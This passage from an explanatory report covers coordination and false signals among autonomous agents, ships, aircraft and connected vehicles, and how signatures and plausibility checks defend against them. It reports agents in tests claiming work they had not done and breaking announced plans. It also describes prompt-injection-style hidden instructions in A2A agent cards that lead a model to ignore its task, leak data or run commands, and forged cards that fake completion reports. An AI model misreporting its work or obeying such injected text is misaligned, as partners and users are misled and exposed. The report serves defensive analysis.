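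Better predictions would reduce the time lost to waiting. Subramanian and colleagues used records from 97 repositories to simulate delaying some pull requests so that they wouldn't overlap with others. The table shows the results for the median repository.

| Policy | File overlaps avoided | Increase in total time |
|---|---|---|
| Work on one request at a time | 100% | 167% |
| Delay only requests that will overlap, with perfect foresight | 100% | 33% |
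| Delay requests that seem likely to overlap | 92% | 65% |

Perfect declarations would therefore avoid every overlap with about half the delay of the realistic predictions, but would still increase total time by a third to prevent overlaps that are often harmless. Git takes a median of 0.02 seconds to check whether two finished changes merge, so for small tasks it may be faster to let agents work and check every pair of changes afterward. Declarations are more useful when redoing the work would take a lot of time or effort.

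### Changes that merge cleanly and then fail

Git compares text, so it cannot tell whether two changes work together. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a program that keeps prices in a database. One agent adds a cache that temporarily stores recent prices, and makes the existing update function clear it. Another agent, working from the original code, adds a way to update many prices at once. The changes merge without a conflict, but the bulk update does not clear the cache, so the program keeps showing a price of 100 after it has dropped to 80.

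To count such failures, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each change alone and on the two combined. If F_A and F_B are the tests that fail with each change alone, and F_AB those that fail with both, the number of failures due to the combination is

Δ = |F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|.

The separate changes and the merged code need to be run against the same tests. At first, Xia and colleagues ran only an agent's own tests on its separate change, but ran both agents' tests on the merged code. As a result, some changes that were already faulty seemed to fail because of the merge.

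With the corrected method, agents redid 417 pairs of changes that developers had already merged into Django, a widely used web framework. Only 1 of 834 runs failed because the two changes were combined. In harder cases constructed from 12 real Django functions, a script renamed a function, added a required input or changed the type of its result while GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old version. Of these 108 runs, 105 failed.

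Neither figure measures how often such failures happen in practice. Developers had probably made the merged changes compatible during review, and the constructed cases contained deliberate breakages. Measuring that rate would require records of parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

A message describing the other change prevented the failure in 82 percent of the constructed runs. But that message accurately described a finished change, while an agent announcing its intent can describe only a plan. Xia and colleagues did not test messages that agents wrote while working.

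A list of files to edit would not reliably catch these cases, because an agent can depend on a function without editing the file that contains it. A more complete check would compare what each agent reads as well as what it writes. If R and W are the resources that each agent reads and writes, the plans may interfere when

(W_A ∩ W_B) ∪ (W_A ∩ R_B) ∪ (R_A ∩ W_B) ≠ ∅.

In the price example, the check would flag the two changes because the first agent's cache reads from the database and the second agent's bulk update writes to it. The check would also produce more false alarms, since many parts of a program may use the same function. *ATM* (Huang, 2026) tries to limit false alarms by comparing regions within a file, along with what each change reads and writes. But the system is for agents under a single authority, so it does not address rival principals.

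### Watching the work instead

Agents can also coordinate by watching one another's edits. In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), up to five agents write in one shared document and see each other's changes within a fraction of a second. The document uses a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), which gives every agent the same final text whatever order the edits arrive in. Agents skip work that others have finished, reuse the names others have chosen, and back off when another agent is editing the same region.

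The agents send no messages and announce only which tasks they are claiming. A first agent divides the program into tasks, and each of the others claims one by writing its name beside it. It waits 50 milliseconds and starts if its name is still there. If two agents claim the same task, a fixed rule based on a counter and their identifiers picks the winner. Pugachev reports a median delay of 50 milliseconds for edits, with 95 percent arriving within 200 milliseconds. If a competing claim takes longer than the 50-millisecond wait to arrive, two agents could each see their own name and start the same task.

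Pugachev compared parallel and sequential work on six small web programs, with 50 runs of each per program.

| Program | In sequence | In parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 s | 35.9 s | −21% | −11% |
| Registration form | 56.1 s | 52.2 s | −7% | +10% |
| Text editor | 69.3 s | 64.3 s | −7% | −12% |
| Work timer | 56.3 s | 76.5 s | +36% | +82% |
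| Dashboard | 64.4 s | 83.2 s | +29% | +98% |
| Algorithm visualizer | 66.4 s | 92.6 s | +39% | +189% |

Overall, parallel work was 13.1 percent slower. Pugachev points out that the parallel agents wrote much more code for the three slow programs and were faster per character on five of the six programs. But writing code faster doesn't help the user if the program is finished later, and unnecessary code may itself be a sign of poor coordination. A Claude model rated the parallel programs higher for performance but 7.7 percent lower for code quality.

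No run had a merge failure, because the shared document makes them impossible, but the code could still contain conflicts of meaning, such as two definitions of the same thing. After inspecting 60 of the 600 runs, Pugachev estimates that 5 to 10 percent had such conflicts. The same passage gives rates of 20 percent for simple tasks and 80 percent for complex ones. Any average of those two rates would be at least 20 percent, so the true overall rate is unclear.

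Pugachev did not compare watching with announcing, so the two approaches have not been scored on the same scale. Watching avoids broken promises because agents respond to code that already exists. But an agent may have built a lot on the wrong design before the others see enough to react. Watching also requires agents to read one another's unfinished work, which rival firms may refuse to allow because it reveals much more than announcing a scope does.

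In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), agents share a workspace that detects conflicting edits to a file. Each agent also labels its code with comments giving its name and the purpose of each block, so an agent that opens the file later can see why the code is there before changing it.

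## False signals and the harm they do

A coding agent that labels its work with its own name could just as easily use another agent's name. The agents in the tests had no reason to do this, but some people who share roads, seas and airspace have reasons to send false signals. If a rule makes others yield when they receive a signal, anyone who can send that signal can make them yield.

Suppose vans at the crossing must wait whenever another van announces "I am going." A van at the crossing has no reason to lie about this, but someone with a transmitter in a nearby building could send the same message without having a van there, and would lose nothing by doing so. Every van that follows the rule would then wait for as long as the messages continued.

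False signals differ mainly in who sends them:

| Sender | Example | What a trusting receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider posing as someone else | A transmitter on the ground imitates an aircraft. | A crew climbs or descends to avoid nothing. |
| One sender posing as many | A car invents a line of 20 others. | A traffic light gives an empty lane a long green. |
| An authorized sender who lies | A stopped car reports that it is moving fast. | The car behind speeds up and hits it. |
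| An honest sender with corrupted data | A ship broadcasts a position that its navigation system got wrong. | Another ship avoids the wrong place. |
| A legitimate participant who exaggerates urgency | A van on a routine delivery claims an emergency. | Other vans let it go first. |

A signature check helps mainly against outsiders, because the other senders can all have valid credentials.

### False positions at sea

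On 22 November 2026, ship-tracking sites showed an Iranian supertanker called the Khat Shekan starting to leave the Persian Gulf. By the next day it had apparently passed the US naval blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. According to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), the position was very likely fake and the ship may not exist. It had no IMO number, the identifier a ship keeps for its whole working life, and no recorded voyages before that weekend. Analysts guessed that Iran wanted to make traffic harder to monitor.

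An autonomous ship that relied on AIS alone might give way to a ship that exists only in false AIS reports, and turn toward real traffic or shallow water. Real ships also send false reports. gCaptain notes that before the 2026 war, tankers carrying Iranian oil under US sanctions often faked their positions or took the identities of scrapped ships.

A ship can also broadcast a false position without its crew knowing. AIS gets the position from satellite navigation such as GPS, whose civilian signals usually carry no proof of origin. If a counterfeit signal overpowers the real one, the ship's receiver calculates the wrong position and AIS broadcasts it. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver may have no position.

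In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels, collected from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They looked for places where many ships reported impossible movements at once, such as sailing over land. They found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of GPS spoofing. These figures leave out ships that falsify their own reports, because that affects only one vessel at a time.

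An error of a single mile can hide a collision course. In the earlier example, a container ship and a tanker would collide in 20 minutes. If interference moves only the tanker's reported position 1 nautical mile north, its relative position becomes r = (4, 5), and the same formulas give

t* = 108/288 hours = 22.5 minutes, and d* = |(−0.5, 0.5)| ≈ 0.7 miles.

Software that trusted AIS might conclude that the ships will pass safely. Radar and a compass bearing would still show the danger.

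The false position can also mislead the ship's own crew. In May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea and was stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues attribute the accident to GPS spoofing, and they found the same pattern at the same place in their data from January.

They also found spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the war. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming of satellites* (Harding, 2026) reports that by November 2026, jamming there was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. Interference also occurs outside war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) begins with seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach on the night of 29 January 2026.

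On 17 June 2025, the oil tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided and caught fire 24 nautical miles off the United Arab Emirates, near the Strait of Hormuz, days after Iran and Israel had begun firing missiles at each other. Citing preliminary information, the UAE's energy ministry concluded that one of the ships had probably misjudged its navigation. MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports that the ministry drew no link to interference. The shipping company Frontline also called it a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict, according to Lloyd's List, which adds that Front Eagle's AIS had suffered interference more than 24 hours before the collision.

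Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* puts more weight on interference, noting that GPS interference was active in the area at the time and that AIS plots show the ships turning toward each other just before they collided. But interference could have distorted those plots, so they are weak evidence of how the ships moved. It may have made the crews' work harder, but the published evidence does not show that it caused the collision.

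### Phantom aircraft near Washington

A false TCAS alert has a stronger effect than a false ship position because pilots must act on it immediately, even against a controller's instruction. A controller whose radar shows no other aircraft nearby therefore can't overrule a false TCAS command to descend.

TCAS does not authenticate the signals it receives. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues demonstrated attacks on a certified aircraft test system in *On a Collision Course*. On 21 January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, that false signals can make nonexistent aircraft appear on cockpit displays and trigger instructions to climb or descend. CISA knew of no mitigation for this flaw.

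The advisory also describes a flaw that lets an attacker posing as a ground station switch off TCAS instructions on aircraft with older transponders. Airlines can fix this flaw by upgrading the transponder or moving to ACAS X, but ACAS X can still react to phantom aircraft. Simulated attacks on its standardized software triggered an alert in 44 percent of cases, and in 79 percent at lower altitudes. The alerts made aircraft deviate by 590 feet on average.

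CISA considered both flaws unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory. Thirty-nine days later, on the morning of 1 March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington began receiving alerts about an aircraft that nobody could see. The alerts continued for about three hours.

*Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto et al., 2026) reconstructs the events from radio recordings and the aircraft's own broadcasts. Ten aircraft received alerts, and eight of them were instructed to maneuver. The crews who described their instructions reported a TCAS command to descend while at roughly 1,200 feet. Three aircraft broke off their landings. Pilots saw no other aircraft, and controllers knew of no traffic there. A letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) counts ten instructions, but it covers the whole first week of March.

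Officials disagreed about who was responsible. According to the letter, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system operating outside agreed limits. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA's acting head confirmed a senator's similar account, in which the Navy also took part in the testing. But the Secret Service denied testing on that date, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

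Longo and colleagues argue that the pattern fits a deliberate attack better than a fault or ordinary interference. The phantom's altitude was the same in 106 of 110 broadcasts, and its apparent position moved with the aircraft that detected it. They conclude that a transmitter on the ground was probably imitating an aircraft.

This is compatible with the FAA's explanation because, as Longo and colleagues point out, a counter-drone system could create false traffic to keep aircraft out of a protected area. Their data describe the signal but can't show what its operator intended. The crews had to respond the same way whether the cause was an attack or a badly run test.

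False alerts could also weaken the rule that pilots must follow TCAS alerts. Pilots who come to distrust TCAS may hesitate when a real aircraft is approaching, which the rule was meant to prevent.

### One car against a traffic light

On roads, a false report can affect drivers who never receive it. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studies I-SIG, a traffic signal system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. I-SIG uses position and speed reports from approaching vehicles to decide how long each light stays green.

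In simulations, one lying car could make the system plan for dozens of vehicles that did not exist, or hold a green light for a late arrival. Trend Micro's *Study* gives the results. With honest reports, I-SIG reduced total delay by 27 percent. One lying car then increased the delay by 68 percent, which left traffic worse off than with no system at all:

0.73 × 1.68 ≈ 1.23, or 23 percent more delay.

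A false report of one car's position made a fifth of the cars at a junction take seven minutes to get through instead of the usual half a minute, according to Boing Boing's *US smart traffic flow systems vulnerability would allow a single car to mess up intersection timing* (2018). The drivers were obeying a red light, and the system controlling the light had accepted the false report. Because status sharing had become the basis for prescriptive cooperation, the report worked like a command to everyone at the junction.

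*Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) later examined a more realistic attacker, who does not know how I-SIG makes its decisions and must approximate them with a substitute model.

### From a false message to a crash

Many studies of false vehicle-to-everything (V2X) messages record the messages and test whether software can detect them, but do not show how a vehicle would have reacted if it had accepted them as true. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation that feeds each vehicle's reaction back into the traffic, so that later messages reflect it.

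The simulation covered an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers and 150 others adjusted their speed in response to messages. It used 76 kinds of false message in nine groups, testing each group separately and then all of them together. The last column counts collisions in which at least one vehicle was acting on false information.

| False information | Collisions | Vehicle acting on false information |
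|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 |
| Speed | 105 | 17 |
| Identity, including invented vehicles | 76 | 7 |
| Heading | 75 | 0 |
| Position | 74 | 1 |
| Vehicle size | 66 | 0 |
| Too many messages | 65 | 0 |
| Acceleration | 62 | 3 |
| Old or repeated messages | 61 | 0 |
| Attacks on specific safety functions | 60 | 1 |
| All groups together | 66 | 7 |

In one collision, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s (166 km/h). The car behind it accelerated from almost a standstill and hit it two seconds later at 24 km/h.

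Only the speed group clearly stands out. The other eight range from 60 to 76 collisions, and several are below the honest run. Differences of that size may be chance. Gaber and colleagues ran one traffic scenario with one fixed set of random numbers, so the table can't show how much the totals normally vary. They also caution that a vehicle acting on false information did not necessarily crash because of it.

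The collision totals don't measure all of the harm. When vehicles signaled false sizes, the total stayed at 66, but the number of encounters in which two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding rose from 794 to 861.

The simulation probably overstates how often real cars would crash, because the team turned off the simulator's usual check for a safe following speed while a reacting vehicle was following commands based on messages. A real car with working radar or cameras should detect that the car in front is not moving. The disabled check may also explain the 66 collisions that occurred without any attack.

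A false report can also spread through vehicles that report their own movement accurately. In one sequence, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating. A second car responded by starting to move and accurately reported its own movement. A third car received that report and accelerated too. Checking the second car's message against its actual movement would not have exposed the false report, because the second car's message was true.

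### Forged agent cards and untrue reports

Software agents can fall for false identities. *Safeguarding AI Agents*, by Fu, Chen and colleagues, describes how an attacker could copy a legitimate A2A agent card, change the address, and use a nearly identical name. If a retailer's agent trusts a forged courier card, it could send the recipient's details and its own login credentials to the attacker. The attacker's agent could then report the delivery as "completed" when no courier had collected the parcel.

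A card can also carry hidden instructions. Some client programs copy the descriptions in agent cards into their own language model's prompt. If a program does this without filtering them, a malicious description could make the model ignore its task, reveal private data or run unauthorized commands. The client may be at risk before it assigns any work, because it reads the card to choose an agent.

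Even a genuine agent card can become unreliable. An agent may behave well until clients trust it and then turn malicious, or an attacker may take over its server. Clients learn that a card has changed only when they download it again, so they may keep using a harmful version after its owner has corrected it.

Fu and colleagues consider the A2A protocol secure by design and attribute these risks to how developers use it. That distinction helps developers decide what to fix, but it doesn't protect a client that accepts a convincing copy. Their article describes possible attacks but not how often they occur or succeed.

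The evidence that agents misstate their work comes from tests that gave them no reason to deceive. In CooperBench, some agents reported work they had not done, and a partner that believes such a report builds on code that does not exist. In the dining philosophers test, agents did not always follow their announced plans.

Neither test measures lying, because the agents may have made mistakes or changed their plans. But the receiver faces the same problem either way, since the report comes from a legitimate partner with valid credentials. Agents working for rival firms would also have something to gain from a false report, so the results may not apply to them.

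### Claiming to be in a hurry

The certificate that lets an emergency vehicle request right of way can stop a delivery van from posing as an ambulance, but it does not show whether the ambulance is answering a call. Any rule that favors urgent journeys depends on facts that other road users usually can't check.

Suppose one delivery in five is urgent. An urgent van loses 5 points if it has to wait at the crossing, and an ordinary van loses 1 point. A van that claims to be urgent goes before one that does not, and a coin toss settles ties.

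| | Urgent vans wait | Ordinary vans wait | Average cost per van |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vans are honest | 10% | 60% | 0.58 |
| All vans claim urgency | 50% | 50% | 0.90 |

If the other vans are honest, an ordinary van that falsely signals urgency reduces its chance of waiting from 60 to 10 percent. Every firm has the same reason to lie, and once they all do, the rule is no better than a coin toss. No single lie causes a crash, but urgent deliveries then wait five times as often as they would if everyone were honest.

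Charging for claims of urgency could discourage false ones. If other vans tell the truth, claiming urgency lowers a van's chance of waiting by 50 percentage points. That reduction is worth 0.5 points to an ordinary van and 2.5 points to an urgent one, so a fee of 1 point per claim would give only urgent vans a reason to pay. But a rich firm might pay for routine deliveries, while a poor one could not afford to claim a real emergency. Regulators could instead give each van a limited number of claims, which its owner would have a reason to save for urgent trips.

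## Certificates and signatures

Anyone with a suitable transmitter can broadcast "I am going" in the right format. A digital signature ties the message to a secret number that only its sender holds, so a receiver can detect an impostor.

### From a message to a permission

The sender picks a private key a, a very large random number, and calculates a public key from it. In ECDSA, the method vehicles use in the United States and Europe, the public key is

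A = aG,

where G is an agreed point on a curve and aG means G added to itself a times. Calculating A from a is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to get from A back to a with an ordinary computer. The keys then work as follows:

1. The van calculates a hash of its message.
2. It combines the hash with its private key to produce a signature, and sends both message and signature.
3. The receiver calculates the hash again and uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the message or signed it with a different key.

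A delivery van attaches a certificate to its signed message to show what it is allowed to send, because the signature alone does not show this. In the certificate, an authority lists the van's public key, its permissions and an expiry date, and signs the list. The receiver checks the authority's signature and follows the chain of certificates up to a root authority it already trusts. The receiver can therefore reject the van's request if it asks for an ambulance's right of way.

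An attacker could also record a genuine message and replay it. Signed vehicle messages therefore include the time and place of signing.

### One vehicle with many pseudonyms

The standard IEEE 1609.2 sets the format of signed vehicle messages and certificates. Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, describe the American system for issuing the certificates, known as the SCMS:

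1. **Enrollment.** During setup, an authority confirms that the device is an approved model and gives it an enrollment certificate. The device uses this like a passport when it asks for other certificates.
2. **Batches.** The device receives pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identifier. It gets at least 20 for each week, covering one to three years.
3. **Signing.** It signs every Basic Safety Message, up to 10 a second, and changes certificates often, for example every 5 minutes.
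4. **Revocation.** If the vehicle sends false messages, the system publishes a list entry that makes receivers reject its certificates.

A single permanent certificate would let anyone with a few roadside receivers record a driver's movements. But a vehicle with several certificates that are valid at the same time can pose as several vehicles, which is called a Sybil attack. An earlier American trial avoided this by making each certificate valid for its own 5-minute period.

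| | Trial | SCMS |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of each certificate | 5 minutes | 1 week |
| Certificates for three years | 315,360 | 3,120 |
| Identities available at any moment | 1 | 20 |

The trial's scheme needed too much secure storage, and more than 95 percent of the certificates would have expired unused while the car was parked. The Security Credential Management System (SCMS) needs about a hundredth as many certificates, but a hacked car at a traffic light could sign messages as itself and as 19 cars that don't exist.

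Pseudonyms also provide only limited privacy. Someone who records all of a car's messages can still follow it when it changes certificates, because the next message comes from a few meters farther along the same path. Brecht and colleagues aim only to stop eavesdroppers at two distant places from telling that they heard the same car.

### Revoking a vehicle without exposing its past

To revoke a vehicle's certificates, the system must be able to find all of them, but no employee should be able to use that information to track drivers. The SCMS therefore divides the information among separate organizations. A registration authority knows which vehicle is requesting certificates but can't read the encrypted certificates it delivers. A pseudonym authority creates the certificates but doesn't know which vehicle will receive them, because the registration authority shuffles requests from many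 vehicles.

The vehicle doesn't have to send thousands of public keys. It sends one key, A = aG, and a function f. The registration authority calculates a new key for each certificate i, and the pseudonym authority adds a random number cᵢ, so the certificate contains

A + f(i)G + cᵢG, with private key a + f(i) + cᵢ.

Only the vehicle holds a, so only it can sign. The registration authority does not have cᵢ and therefore can't recognize the finished keys.

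For revocation, two further organizations each assign the vehicle a secret seed and hash it once a week. In simplified form,

s(week i) = H(s(week i − 1)).

Every certificate carries a code derived from both seeds for its week. To revoke a vehicle's certificates, the system publishes the two current seeds. Receivers can then calculate the vehicle's codes for this week and all later ones, but they can't run the hash backward, so its earlier journeys stay private.

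One entry in the revocation list takes about 40 bytes, while listing three years of one vehicle's certificates individually, at 8 bytes each, would take about 25,000 bytes. Even so, Brecht and colleagues assume that a car may have room for only 10,000 entries. Revoking one in a thousand of 250 million vehicles would produce 250,000 entries, and each car's software would have to select which to keep.

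The revocation list also takes time to spread. Brecht and colleagues cite a simulation in which a single roadside transmitter, with cars passing the list to one another, covered Zurich within a few hours. A car keeps accepting the revoked certificates until it receives the list.

Engineers long disagreed about whether to revoke pseudonyms. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) reports that standards bodies proposed revoking only long-term credentials. A vehicle then cannot get new certificates but can still use those it already has, which could last three years under the American scheme. In the European system, vehicles request new short-term certificates, called authorization tickets, when they have only a few left, according to ETSI's *Security management messages communication requirements and distribution protocols* (2024).

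An unpublished risk assessment for the SCMS found that attacks on the system posed no direct danger to life, but it assumed that messages would only warn a human driver. That conclusion does not apply to an automated van that brakes or pulls out in response to a message.

### Message size and verification load

Signatures and certificates take up most of a signed safety message. *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (2026) gives these sizes:

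| Part | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and other safety data | 39 |
| Header | 28 |
| Signature | 64 |
| Certificate | 170 |
| **Total** | **301** |

To save space, a sender can replace the certificate in most messages with an 8-byte digest. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026), which assumes a smaller certificate, estimates 212 bytes for a message with the full certificate and 122 for one with a digest. At ten messages a second, a sender that includes the certificate in every fifth message transmits 700 bytes each half second instead of 1,060. But a newly arrived receiver can't check any of that sender's messages until it gets the full certificate, which can take up to half a second, enough time for a van at 50 km/h to travel about 7 m.

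A vehicle signs only its own messages but may have to check those from every other vehicle in range. If 100 vehicles in range each send 10 messages a second, it has 1,000 signatures to check per second. It can reduce the load by checking only messages that would affect its next move.

Quantum computers would make both problems worse, because a large enough one could calculate private keys from ECDSA public keys. The replacement signatures are much larger, at 2,420 bytes for the standardized method ML-DSA-44. According to *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026), a cooperative awareness message with both old and new signatures and a full certificate would take 6,516 bytes. Twelve vehicles each sending 10 of these a second would exceed the capacity of a 6-megabit-per-second channel. The paper's method reduces the message to 1,644 bytes,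 which raises the limit to about 45 vehicles.

Some new signature methods are also slow to check. *Quantum-Seeded Distributed Post-Quantum Group Signatures for 5G V2X Communications* (2026) measured a checking time of 11 milliseconds per message for one of them. A processor checking one message at a time could keep up with only nine vehicles if each sent 10 messages a second. The method is for hazard alerts, though, which vehicles send much less often.

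### Why ships and aircraft still send unsigned signals

AIS, ADS-B and TCAS have no built-in way to authenticate a sender. *AIS Authentication Using Certificateless Cryptography* (Rousselot, Cuppens and Bouakkaz) attributes the lack of authentication in AIS to a design that did not consider security.

AIS and ADS-B messages have little room for signatures. An AIS time slot holds 256 bits and an ADS-B message has 56 bits of content, while an ECDSA signature takes 512. Signing one report would need at least two extra AIS slots or ten extra ADS-B messages, on channels that are already busy. TCAS transponders also have little time to sign anything. TCAS measures distance from the delay in a transponder's reply, so the transponder must answer after a fixed 128 microseconds.

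Old equipment also slows the switch to signed messages. Ships and aircraft stay in service for decades, and as long as some of them can't sign, the rest have to accept unsigned messages, so an attacker can leave the signature off. The first owners to pay for signing equipment gain little protection.

At sea, signatures will probably be sent over the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), a newer radio system with more capacity than AIS. IALA, the international organization for marine navigation aids, describes a method that broadcasts a signature immediately after the AIS message. Older receivers can still read the message and ignore the signature. IALA reports successful live trials, and one of its working groups is drafting a guideline.

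Several organizations have to act before ships can rely on VDES. *A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* reports that one UN agency had to arrange the radio frequencies, another body has begun preparing equipment tests, and the IMO has resolved to add VDES to its main safety convention. IALA expected deployment to start in 2026. Governments would also have to recognize one another's certificates, and the Norwegian research institute SINTEF notes that this is complicated because shipping is international.

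Signatures would expose invented ships, but a ship like the MSC Antonia would simply have signed the false positions that its navigation system supplied.

### What a signed agent card proves

A2A version 1.0 lets a provider sign its agent card. The courier would do this in four steps:

1. Remove any existing signatures, and drop optional fields that nobody has filled in.
2. Put the rest in canonical form, with field names in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces. For example, `{"name": "Courier", "description": "Parcels"}` becomes `{"description":"Parcels","name":"Courier"}`.
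3. Write a header that identifies the key and the signing method. The header can also include a web address for the public key.
4. Sign the header and the card together, and attach the signature.

The retailer's agent puts the card it received into the same canonical form, finds the public key and checks the signature. Without that form, a registry that reordered the fields would break the signature even though the card's meaning had not changed.

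Finding the right key is the weak point. An attacker can forge a card, sign it with their own key and give a web address that hosts the key. The signature will be valid, so the client needs to know beforehand which keys or addresses belong to the courier.

Signing a card and checking its signature are both optional. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes them as separate settings. A client that turns on checking rejects every unsigned card, because an attacker could otherwise defeat the check by deleting the signature. This means the client can't use honest agents whose providers don't sign. Unlike a secure connection, a signature still protects a card that has passed through a registry or a cache.

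| Question about the courier's card | Does a valid signature answer it? |
|---|---|
| Has anyone altered it since signing? | Yes |
| Did the courier publish it? | Yes, if the client knows the courier's key |
| Is it the latest version? | No, because an old card keeps its valid signature |
| Can the agent do what the card lists? | No |
| Does the agent have authority to act for someone? | No |
| Will the agent keep its word? | No |

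Ghumare makes a similar distinction, and advises clients to check the signature before separately deciding whether to delegate work to that organization. A vehicle's certificate offers more assurance because an outside authority has approved the device and granted its permissions, whereas the courier writes its own card.

*Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), objected that A2A did not verify an agent's identity and that cards revealed all of an agent's capabilities to anyone who read them. The first objection overlooks A2A's optional signing, but it is fair for clients that never check signatures. The draft was due to expire in September 2026.

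An agent needs a separate credential to prove its authority. When the courier's agent pauses a task to ask for access to the retailer's account, the request can travel back through a chain of agents. Ghumare warns that if the credential returns by the same route, every agent along the way can read it. The specification therefore recommends sending it directly to the agent that needs it.

### Standards for the identity of AI agents

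In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on how to identify agents and control what they may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that vehicle engineers have already had to answer, such as how to issue and revoke keys. It also asks how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and whether its identity should be permanent or last for a single task.

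The planned project would apply existing standards, including OAuth, which lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password. It would begin with agents inside a single organization and initially exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, so it would not yet help when agents from rival firms use the same file.

Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses to the paper. NIST has since used the comments in a series of posts, including Booth's October post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). NIST also separately requested information about securing AI agents. In response, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, warned that people expect finer control over agents than current identity systems provide.

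The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is developing a way for automated programs to authenticate themselves to websites, as Flanagan (2026) explains in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announces a framework meant to work across agent protocols.

Knowing an agent's identity is not enough for a service to decide whether to accept its request. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares this to knowing who is at the door but not whether to let them in. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure logins, argues that agents should carry proof of what a person authorized and within what limits. With such proof, a courier could confirm that the retailer's agent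 may spend up to $50 on a delivery, but not that it will pay on time.

Participants at the IETF's November meeting also discussed what an identifier should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, notes that one piece of software can run as many separate copies, and that an agent can create subagents for parts of a task. A service may need to know only that a subagent has permission, not who gave it.

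Flanagan's main concern is privacy. If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, services could combine their records and learn about its user's health, job search or finances. Temporary identifiers would make this harder, but they could also let one agent pose as many, just as the 20 weekly certificates let one car pose as many cars.

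## Checking a signal before acting on it

A stopped car with a valid certificate can still report that it is moving. To catch this, the receiver has to check the message's contents against physical limits, the sender's earlier messages, a map, its own sensor readings and data from other vehicles.

### Five kinds of check

ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) sorts these tests into five classes.

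| The receiver compares a message with | Example of a suspicious status message |
|---|---|
| Limits on plausible values | The speed is too high for that type of vehicle. |
| The sender's earlier messages | The position has changed too little for the reported speed. |
| A map and other local knowledge | The position is inside a building. |
| The receiver's own sensors | Radar shows a different position. |
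| The sender's other types of message, or other vehicles' messages | Two vehicles claim to be in the same place. |

The first two classes need no extra equipment. For example, a receiver can flag a sender if

|d − v̄ · Δt| > ε,

where d is the distance between two reported positions, v̄ is the average reported speed, Δt is the time between the messages, and ε allows for measurement error. In the simulated crash that Gaber and colleagues describe, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s. If it also reported its true position, it would have moved 0 m in a second instead of 46, and the check would have caught it. A small ε catches smaller lies but also flags honest vehicles with poor satellite reception.

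A careful liar can invent a phantom car whose positions, speeds and headings all agree and follow a real road. This passes the first three classes of check. Radar or a camera would expose it, but only if its claimed position is in view. Messages are most useful when they describe vehicles the receiver can't see, which are the ones its sensors can't check.

Vehicles also broadcast hazard warnings, which receivers can check against the sender's behavior. In ETSI's examples, a warning that traffic has suddenly slowed is suspicious if the sender's next status message shows it traveling at more than 30 km/h without hazard lights. A warning of an approaching emergency vehicle is suspicious if the sender's light bar is off.

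A vehicle that detects a false message can report it to an authority, with the signed message as evidence. The authority may then revoke the sender's certificates. But the vehicle might not upload its report until it reaches home Wi-Fi or a charging station, and it doesn't wait for a verdict before acting. The standard leaves the vehicle's immediate reaction, such as whether a van at a crossing should go, to its maker.

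### Agreement among neighbors

If one van can't see a reported car, another van may have a clear view. Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *CATS*, built a system around this idea for vehicles that share what their sensors detect:

1. Each receiver compares the reported objects with what its own sensors show. It votes for the sender if they agree, votes against it if they clearly conflict, and doesn't vote if it can't tell.
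2. A central authority combines the votes and marks each vehicle as trusted, untrusted or banned.
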